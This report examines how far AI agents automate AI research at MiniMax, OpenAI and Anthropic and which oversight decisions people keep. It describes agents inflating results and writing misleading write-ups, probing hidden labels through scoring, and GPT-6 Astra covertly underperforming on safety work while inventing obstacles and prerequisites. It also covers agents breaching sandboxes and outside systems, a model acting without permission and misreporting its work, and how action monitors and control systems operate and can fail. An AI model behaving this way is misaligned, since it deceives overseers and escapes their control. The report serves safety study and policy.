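MiniMax's M2.7 is a language model, so its case is closer to frontier development. MiniMax calls it the company's first model to participate deeply in its own evolution. An internal version of M2.7 built a workspace for research agents, with tools, memory and safety limits. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, people wrote none of the workspace's code.

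MiniMax's reinforcement-learning team uses this workspace every day. A researcher first discusses an idea with the agent, which looks up related papers, prepares the data and launches the experiment. During the run, the agent reads logs, investigates unusual measurements, fixes code and adjusts configurations. Researchers review the results and make the major decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes a diagram of the workflow that marks some stages as autonomous and others as joint work between people and AI.

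MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow. The technical report describes the same figure as a share of the team's "daily iteration workload". MiniMax doesn't explain in either account whether it counted hours, tasks or something else. The percentage refers to one team's work and doesn't measure how many variants the model designed.

The share of the work an agent does can differ widely from the share of variants that include a change it proposed. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on experiments: 20 choosing what to try, 40 writing code and launching runs, and 40 watching the runs and fixing problems. If an agent takes over the last 40 hours, it does 40% of the work, but people still design every variant. If the agent also starts lowering the learning rate whenever training becomes unstable, many variants will include a change it proposed, although its share of the hours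 will hardly change.

M2.7 probably makes some changes of this kind. MiniMax says the model identifies and configures "subtle yet key changes" during experiments and improved its own "learning process". However, the company gives no example of a training recipe that M2.7 designed and doesn't say how many changes the model made.

In MiniMax's most striking example, the loop of more than 100 unattended rounds, M2.7 changed a scaffold and not the weights. It wrote more specific instructions for the model using the scaffold and added a check that detects when the model is repeating itself. It also searched for better sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token from the scores its network produces. One of them is the temperature, T:

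p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the network's score for token i, and p_i is the probability of picking that token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The weights and scores are the same in both cases, so a better temperature can improve a model's test results without creating a new variant.

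MiniMax does not say whether the internal tests used to measure the loop's 30% gain were separate from those used to choose which changes to keep. If they were the same, some of the gain probably comes from keeping changes that scored well by chance.

M2.7 did train models on its own in a different experiment, using 22 machine-learning competitions from the MLE Bench Lite benchmark. It had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. After each attempt, it wrote notes and criticized its own work. In the best of three trials, it won 15 medals, nine of them gold. Its average medal rate was 66.6%, compared with 51.5% for the earlier M2.5. These results are evidence of skill at running experiments, but they do not show that M2.7 can design its successor, because the models it trained were small and made for specific competition problems.

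### GPT-5.3-Codex's part in its own development

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions of the model to help develop later ones. Researchers had Codex monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training, and analyze the quality of the model's interactions with users. Codex also proposed fixes and built applications that showed researchers how the new model's behavior differed from that of earlier models.

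Engineers used Codex to adapt the scaffold and find errors in how the scaffold presented information to the model. The team also used early versions of the model to manage its deployment, and during the launch Codex helped adjust the number of processors as traffic changed. During early testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more the new model achieved in each turn of a conversation. Codex wrote simple programs to recognize progress, clarifying questions and positive or negative reactions, ran them on all the session logs, and reported the results.

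Of these contributions, only the work on training could have produced a new variant, and only if a fix changed the training recipe. OpenAI doesn't say what kinds of fixes Codex proposed or which ones staff accepted. It also doesn't say that Codex launched any training runs, whereas MiniMax says its agent did.

| Step | MiniMax M2.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Researcher, in discussion with the agent | Agent proposed some fixes; otherwise not stated |
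| Implement it | Agent does much of the coding and configuration | Agent did some debugging and scaffold work |
| Launch a run | Agent | Not stated |
| Evaluate the result | Agent analyzes, researcher reviews | Agent and researchers |
| Keep or discard the change | Researcher, at least for major decisions | Not stated |
| Scale up or release | Not stated | Agent helped manage deployment; release decision not stated |

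### Later reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for agents doing different kinds of research work. It reported that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one. The rate was 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

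Launching a training run is probably harder for an agent than monitoring one, because the code, data, settings and access rights all have to be correct. Monitoring mostly requires the agent to read measurements and recognize problems.

These rates apply only to tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so the 35% figure is not the share of OpenAI's training runs that agents launch. The rates do suggest how difficult it is to automate several steps in a row. If success at each step were independent, an agent would build an environment, launch a run in it and monitor that run without help only about 8% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). The real figure could be higher, since an agent that succeeds at one step may be more likely to succeed at the next.

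People often step in even when the agent succeeds. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents nevertheless now provide much of the help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several teams had held office hours for people whose experiments were failing, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

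Agents with access to training systems can also damage them. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs isolated environments for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

Anthropic measures automation across its whole research and development effort. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26% covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how often Claude launches a training run or chooses what to change in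 one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Meta's reviewers approve every stage of A-MLE's tasks, but people cannot do this for so many agents, so Anthropic has software check each action before the agent carries it out. In a sample of more than a billion decisions, this monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second monitor reads the records afterward and flags roughly 100,000 of them a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person for review.

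## Whether agents can originate research ideas

To take over the design of new variants, an agent needs good ideas about what to change. In the experiments described so far, agents mostly tuned and combined methods that people had already published. Several tests from 2026 examine more directly whether agents can come up with new methods. Their results at first seem to conflict.

### Efficient experiments, but no inventions

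*Research taste* is the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experiment design and interpretation separately from programming skill. The model being tested only describes experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 processor and reports the results. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time.

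Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed

where both times are for reaching the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

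The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months. Recent models have therefore improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in the quality of their final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn then had a language model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. They did the same for the experts' submissions.

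| Class | Meaning | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains a component that is not in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions was an invention, nor was any of about 1,600 experiments from their best runs. Most of the weaker runs ended in a tuned recipe, and most of the stronger ones in a new combination. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol modified a component in more than one in 30 of its submissions.

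This result suggests that much of experts' everyday design work consists of combining known parts, which agents can now do efficiently. It doesn't show that people are more original than agents, because the experts invented nothing either. Forty hours on one processor may not be enough for an invention.

The experts were better at judging whether a gain was real. The strongest ones measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

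### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention directly by requiring agents to devise a post-training method as good as one in a recent paper they have never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own mistakes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a wrong answer gets a low score, which doesn't tell the model which part was wrong. SDPO shows the model its answer again along with feedback, such as an error message. The model then assigns new probabilities to the tokens of that answer, and training moves its usual predictions toward them:

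loss = Σ_t D(p(· | x, y_<t), p(· | x, f, y_<t))

Here x is the problem, y_<t is the answer before token t, f is the feedback, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If one faulty line crashed a program, the feedback should lower the probability of that line much more than the rest, so the model learns what to change.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to improve on a strong existing method, without internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

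Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their transcripts show both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A developer using such agents would have to check every claimed discovery, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

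Owen and Bye report that no model matched the original SDPO result, even when Epoch AI supplied the paper, so part of the difficulty lies in making an idea work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

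This version of InnovationEval covers a single method, and Epoch AI chose one that had succeeded. The comparison leaves out the many researchers who try to invent a training method and fail. The 15% score therefore shows how far Sol was from a published success, but not how Sol compares with a typical research project.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect a shift in the data given to a model for tables. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for API use, separate funds for processors, and full internet access. They had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning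 conference.

The original authors reviewed and rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But they were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. The agents had also managed hundreds of hours of processor time without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches.

The problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours after testing them on real tables that it had altered. It then argued that the kind of detector it wanted could not exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

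AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the results.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale, comparing more than 90,000 research proposals from agents with human-written papers in the same four fields. Agents were fairly good at identifying the directions a field was pursuing, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers went on to use.

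Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had no option to report failure, which may have led one of them to its sweeping negative conclusion. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. The team also gave GPT-5.6 Sol one of the two questions to check whether another model would do better. It found a more realistic dataset but again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and produced no new contribution.

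Automated reviews are more favorable. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer gave 39 papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45. Papers by people averaged 5.34 if another leading conference had rejected them and 5.59 if it had accepted them. The 0.25 gap between rejected and accepted papers is small compared with the standard deviation of Claude Code's scores, which was 0.70, so the score is a poor guide to whether a paper deserves acceptance. The detailed judgments of experts who had spent months on the same question are stronger evidence, even though they cover only two papers.

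### A problem on which agents beat researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which agents did far better than people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model, which makes mistakes. The study measures success as

performance gap recovered = (s − s_weak) / (s_true − s_weak)

where s is the strong model's score after training, s_weak is the weak model's score, and s_true is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If those last two scores are 60 and 80, a new method that reaches 70 recovers half of the gap.

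The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. However, the agents, unlike the researchers, were free to devise new methods, so the comparison doesn't show that they had better ideas than people would have had.

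Some of the agents' methods went well beyond tuning. One, which recovered 78% of the gap, has the strong model judge each pair of answers itself, using several differently worded prompts. It then estimates when the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong, combines both sources of evidence using Bayes' rule, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. The statistical ideas are all established, but combining them this way is more inventive than changing a learning rate.

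People also influenced which ideas the agents explored by giving each one a different, loosely worded research direction. When Wen and colleagues left the directions out, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, and achieved less. The four Athanor agents also tried few different ideas. Zhou and colleagues call this the clearest limit on the agents' work and attribute it to all four being copies of one model. Adding more copies of an agent may therefore add little variety.

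The 97% may also include some selection error, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some picked lucky random seeds, and some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. But the best method also worked on math and coding data, which suggests that most of its gain was real. Another method worked on math but failed on code.

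When Anthropic tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that its method of getting judgments from the model was too simple. It also notes that agents' ideas tend to depend on features specific to the models and data used to develop them.

A follow-up in August gave stronger evidence that such work can carry over to large models. Anthropic had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to make it safer. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared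 with 72% for the released model.

The follow-up is weaker evidence of originality. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, which the agents refined through repeated testing. The agents outscored 28 safety researchers, but those researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals.

### Choosing the next step

Smaller research decisions are easier to study than whole projects. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers took an unhelpful detour while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Claude Mythos Preview,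 in April 2026, 64% of the time.

These percentages don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each make a good choice 80% of the time, independently of each other. If the test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will make the better choice in about 80% of them, even though it is no more skilled. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments. However, a Claude judge may favor suggestions from other Claude models.

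Anthropic also built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model must pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People often disagree about which idea is better, so this judgment is hard to train or test.

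### Why the results differ

| Test | How agents could measure progress | What was already known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A score, usually within 10 minutes | Useful components | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Anthropic's April study | A score after training runs of under two hours | Useful components and a starting direction | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| InnovationEval | A score after post-training experiments | Earlier methods, but not SDPO | At best, 15% of SDPO's gain |
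| Kirgis and colleagues | Reviews of a draft paper | Related research, but not the answer | Both papers rejected |

Agents did best when they had a clear score, received it quickly, and could build a solution from known parts. These often occur together, so comparing the four studies can't show how much each condition matters.

To isolate the effect of a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and removed the validation data for four of their tasks, so models had to decide how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts whose results set the standard could see their scores, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts working under the same conditions.

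Agents in InnovationEval needed an idea they had not seen, so a clear score was not enough. They also had to match a successful research project, a much higher standard than in Anthropic's April study, where agents could beat the researchers by outperforming a week of tuning.

Quick feedback lets an agent try more ideas and discard the bad ones. But in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 left time and money unused, so slow feedback can't fully explain why it failed. It also had to recognize that its whole approach was failing, which is harder without a score.

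### How much progress depends on new ideas

Anthropic argues that AI development rarely depends on breakthroughs. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at this kind of work. Even if they never develop good research taste, Anthropic expects them to speed up development considerably, because people could concentrate on setting research directions, which is a small part of the work.

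According to OpenAI's data, its agents are also improving rapidly at well-defined work. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out such tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

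METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which also supports the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

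Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two of Kirgis's co-authors, accept in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents can speed up work with a measurable result, such as making models more efficient. But they doubt that this alone will produce broad or explosive progress, because the parts of research that agents can't speed up will hold back the rest.

By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends on how much of the work agents can't do. If agents speed up 95% of AI research by a factor of 100 and leave 5% unchanged, the whole process becomes about 17 times as fast. If they leave half unchanged, it becomes only about twice as fast. Anthropic's argument assumes that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

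## Decisions that people still make

People at frontier AI companies still make several decisions, including which research directions to pursue. OpenAI said in its September 2026 report that people still choose priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company also says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports. These statements describe who has the authority to decide, but not how much a person examines before agreeing, which can differ greatly between a five-minute experiment and a run that takes months.

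### Choosing the goal and the metric

People have the clearest control at the start of a project. In Anthropic's April study of training a strong model with a weaker model's labels, agents designed every experiment, but Anthropic notes that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. High-level planning makes up a small share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this is only limited evidence of human control, because a plan takes few words and a single suggestion from an agent could occupy a team for months.

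Choosing well matters more as the other steps speed up. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Anthropic has tested whether models can choose the next step in a research session better than the researcher did. Claude Mythos Preview often did so, but that test used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so always following the model would often mean dropping a good plan for no benefit.

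### Granting computing power

Whether a person looks at a run before it starts depends largely on what it costs. A review pays for itself if

p · C > h

where p is the chance that the review prevents a wasted run, C is the cost of the run and h is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a review costs $100 and has a 5% chance of preventing waste. It is then worthwhile for any run that costs more than $2,000. A five-minute autoresearch experiment costs well under a dollar, so it makes more sense to run it and look at the result. For a run that costs $2.75 million, like Olmo 3's, the same 5% chance is worth $137,500. Developers also can't repeat a run that large to see whether a good result was luck, so they have to rely more on judgment beforehand.

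Between these extremes, a person may approve a budget instead of individual runs, as Meta's engineers do for their ad-ranking agents.

Executives still decide on the largest training runs. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's security and alignment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. No incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

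The cost of a run is a poor predictor of the harm it could do. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only expensive training runs would not have applied. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each job must also get an ID from a central service called Control Room before it can use a model (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). But if one safety case covers many jobs, people may never look at the individual variants those jobs produce.

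### Accepting a result

A successful small experiment affects a frontier model only if someone accepts the result and adds the change to a large run. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the changes accepted by its staff came from agents.

Reviewers can easily fall behind as agents do more work. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a person worked.

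If five researchers each spend 10 hours a week checking results, and a careful check takes two and a half hours, they can check 20 results a week. If agents produce 200 a week, the researchers have 15 minutes for each, enough to read the agent's summary but not to inspect the code or rerun the key comparison. Their approval then becomes nominal, because it rests on the agent's own account of its work. In Epoch AI's test of invention, the agents wrote accounts that made their results look better than they were.

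The team could instead check only the results that might go into an expensive run. This would make sensible use of limited time, but software would already have discarded most of the candidates, and nobody would notice if one of those was good. Publishing a list of what agents may do without permission would show which actions need a person's approval, but not how carefully that person reviews them.

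### Covert underperformance on safety research

Reviewing results is even harder if an agent does less than it could and doesn't say so. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra does this on some safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* says staff had noticed the model adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. The company's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

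OpenAI tested whether its models perform differently on safety research by writing pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol performed almost the same on both.

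To see what explained the gap, OpenAI then removed some of the attempts. The table's figures come from *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without reasoning that states an intention to hold back covertly | 4.7 |
| Also without reasoning that contains any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

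Stated intentions account for only 0.3 points of the gap, so a reviewer who searched the model's reasoning for an admission would miss almost all of the problem. Most of the gap occurred in attempts where the model expressed at least a brief ethical doubt, but this correlation doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work.

In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra explicitly decided to give less help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures may be too low because they count only cases where the model wrote the decision down. In one case, a researcher asked for data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention it.

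The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in training rated covertly reduced help above both an open refusal and a complete answer. People had chosen the overall goal, but a model's scores determined what training rewarded. OpenAI could not establish whether this grader caused the behavior. The gap disappeared when the company subtracted the weight changes associated with one fine-tuning dataset, which is much like applying a negative task vector. Further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone was responsible.

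OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits that explanation. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that such a surprise shows developers don't understand their models well enough to begin a loop of self-improvement.

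Whatever the cause, a person who sees only a poor result can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent didn't try. Safety methods could then look worse than they are and lose out to methods that make models more capable. Repeating the work with a different model is a partial check. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly after a switch to another model. But repeating the work takes more compute, and the check fails if both models behave the same way. OpenAI had warned in Astra's system card that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance, the AI news site Transformer reported.

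### Continuing or stopping a run

Software stops many small runs when they crash or score badly, but stopping a frontier run for safety reasons also involves people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

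This rule makes stopping the default, so an overworked reviewer is less likely to let a dangerous run continue. With ordinary approvals, the easiest response is usually to agree.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

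In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can cut off a job's access to models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Either a researcher or a monitoring system can give the order, so this decision no longer always needs a person. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to intervene, and that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room.

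The monitors may also become less useful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company can rely less and less on reading models' written reasoning, partly because newer models can manipulate it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring.

### What OpenAI's summer restrictions changed

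OpenAI's response to the July incidents shows how much people's decisions can affect which models a company trains. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, then reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28 after adding new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

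On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI then restricted work on Astra to research environments with stronger security. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

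These percentages also imply the initial split of computing power. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2 and the other models gained about 50.3. Since 50.3 units was a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 293.

| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The restriction cut Astra-class models' share of OpenAI's training from about 25% to 11%, but total training fell by only 2%. OpenAI concludes that when new controls block one use of computing power, researchers will find others. A rule that restricts only the most capable models may therefore barely change the total number of new variants, or even raise it if researchers switch to smaller models that take less compute.

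### Releasing a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The move to staff use matters most for automation, because the model can then begin helping with a wide range of the company's work, including developing its successors. Staff can give it access to the company's code, internal messages and infrastructure (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

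Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. People therefore have the final say, but most of them work for a company that profits from releasing models.

The reviews sometimes block a release. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after tests found that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Reviews can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then paused it after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught.

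Outsiders have begun to examine some of the evidence behind these decisions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to selected resources such as checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

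### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Companies can make approvals depend less on judgment in the moment by deciding in advance what will trigger them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement among the capabilities it tracks. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released externally at the High level for self-improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

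Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the developer has safeguards for it.

But a company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without publishing those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the policy now defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports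 that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Revisions can also make a policy stricter, and OpenAI says it is adding safeguards.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the law require a wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much stronger new model to help build the next one, so that people have time to study the model. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own new frontier models, with an exception for safety research.

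The wait would delay the next model by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the older model:

delay = W · (1 − v_old/v_new)

W is the length of the wait, and v_old and v_new are the speeds of development with the old and new models. If the new model makes development 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait delays its successor by 25 days and a 14-day wait by about five. If it makes development 10 times as fast, the 75-day wait delays the successor by 67.5 days, provided the old model couldn't have finished the job sooner. The rule would therefore have the most effect when self-improvement was fastest, which is when people would most need the time.

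Anthropic's exception for safety research could be hard to enforce. OpenAI's test of Astra showed that the same coding task can look like safety or capabilities research depending on the names and comments in its code. Many methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful.

Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far or not far enough. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that it would make the regulator a single point of failure and let established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

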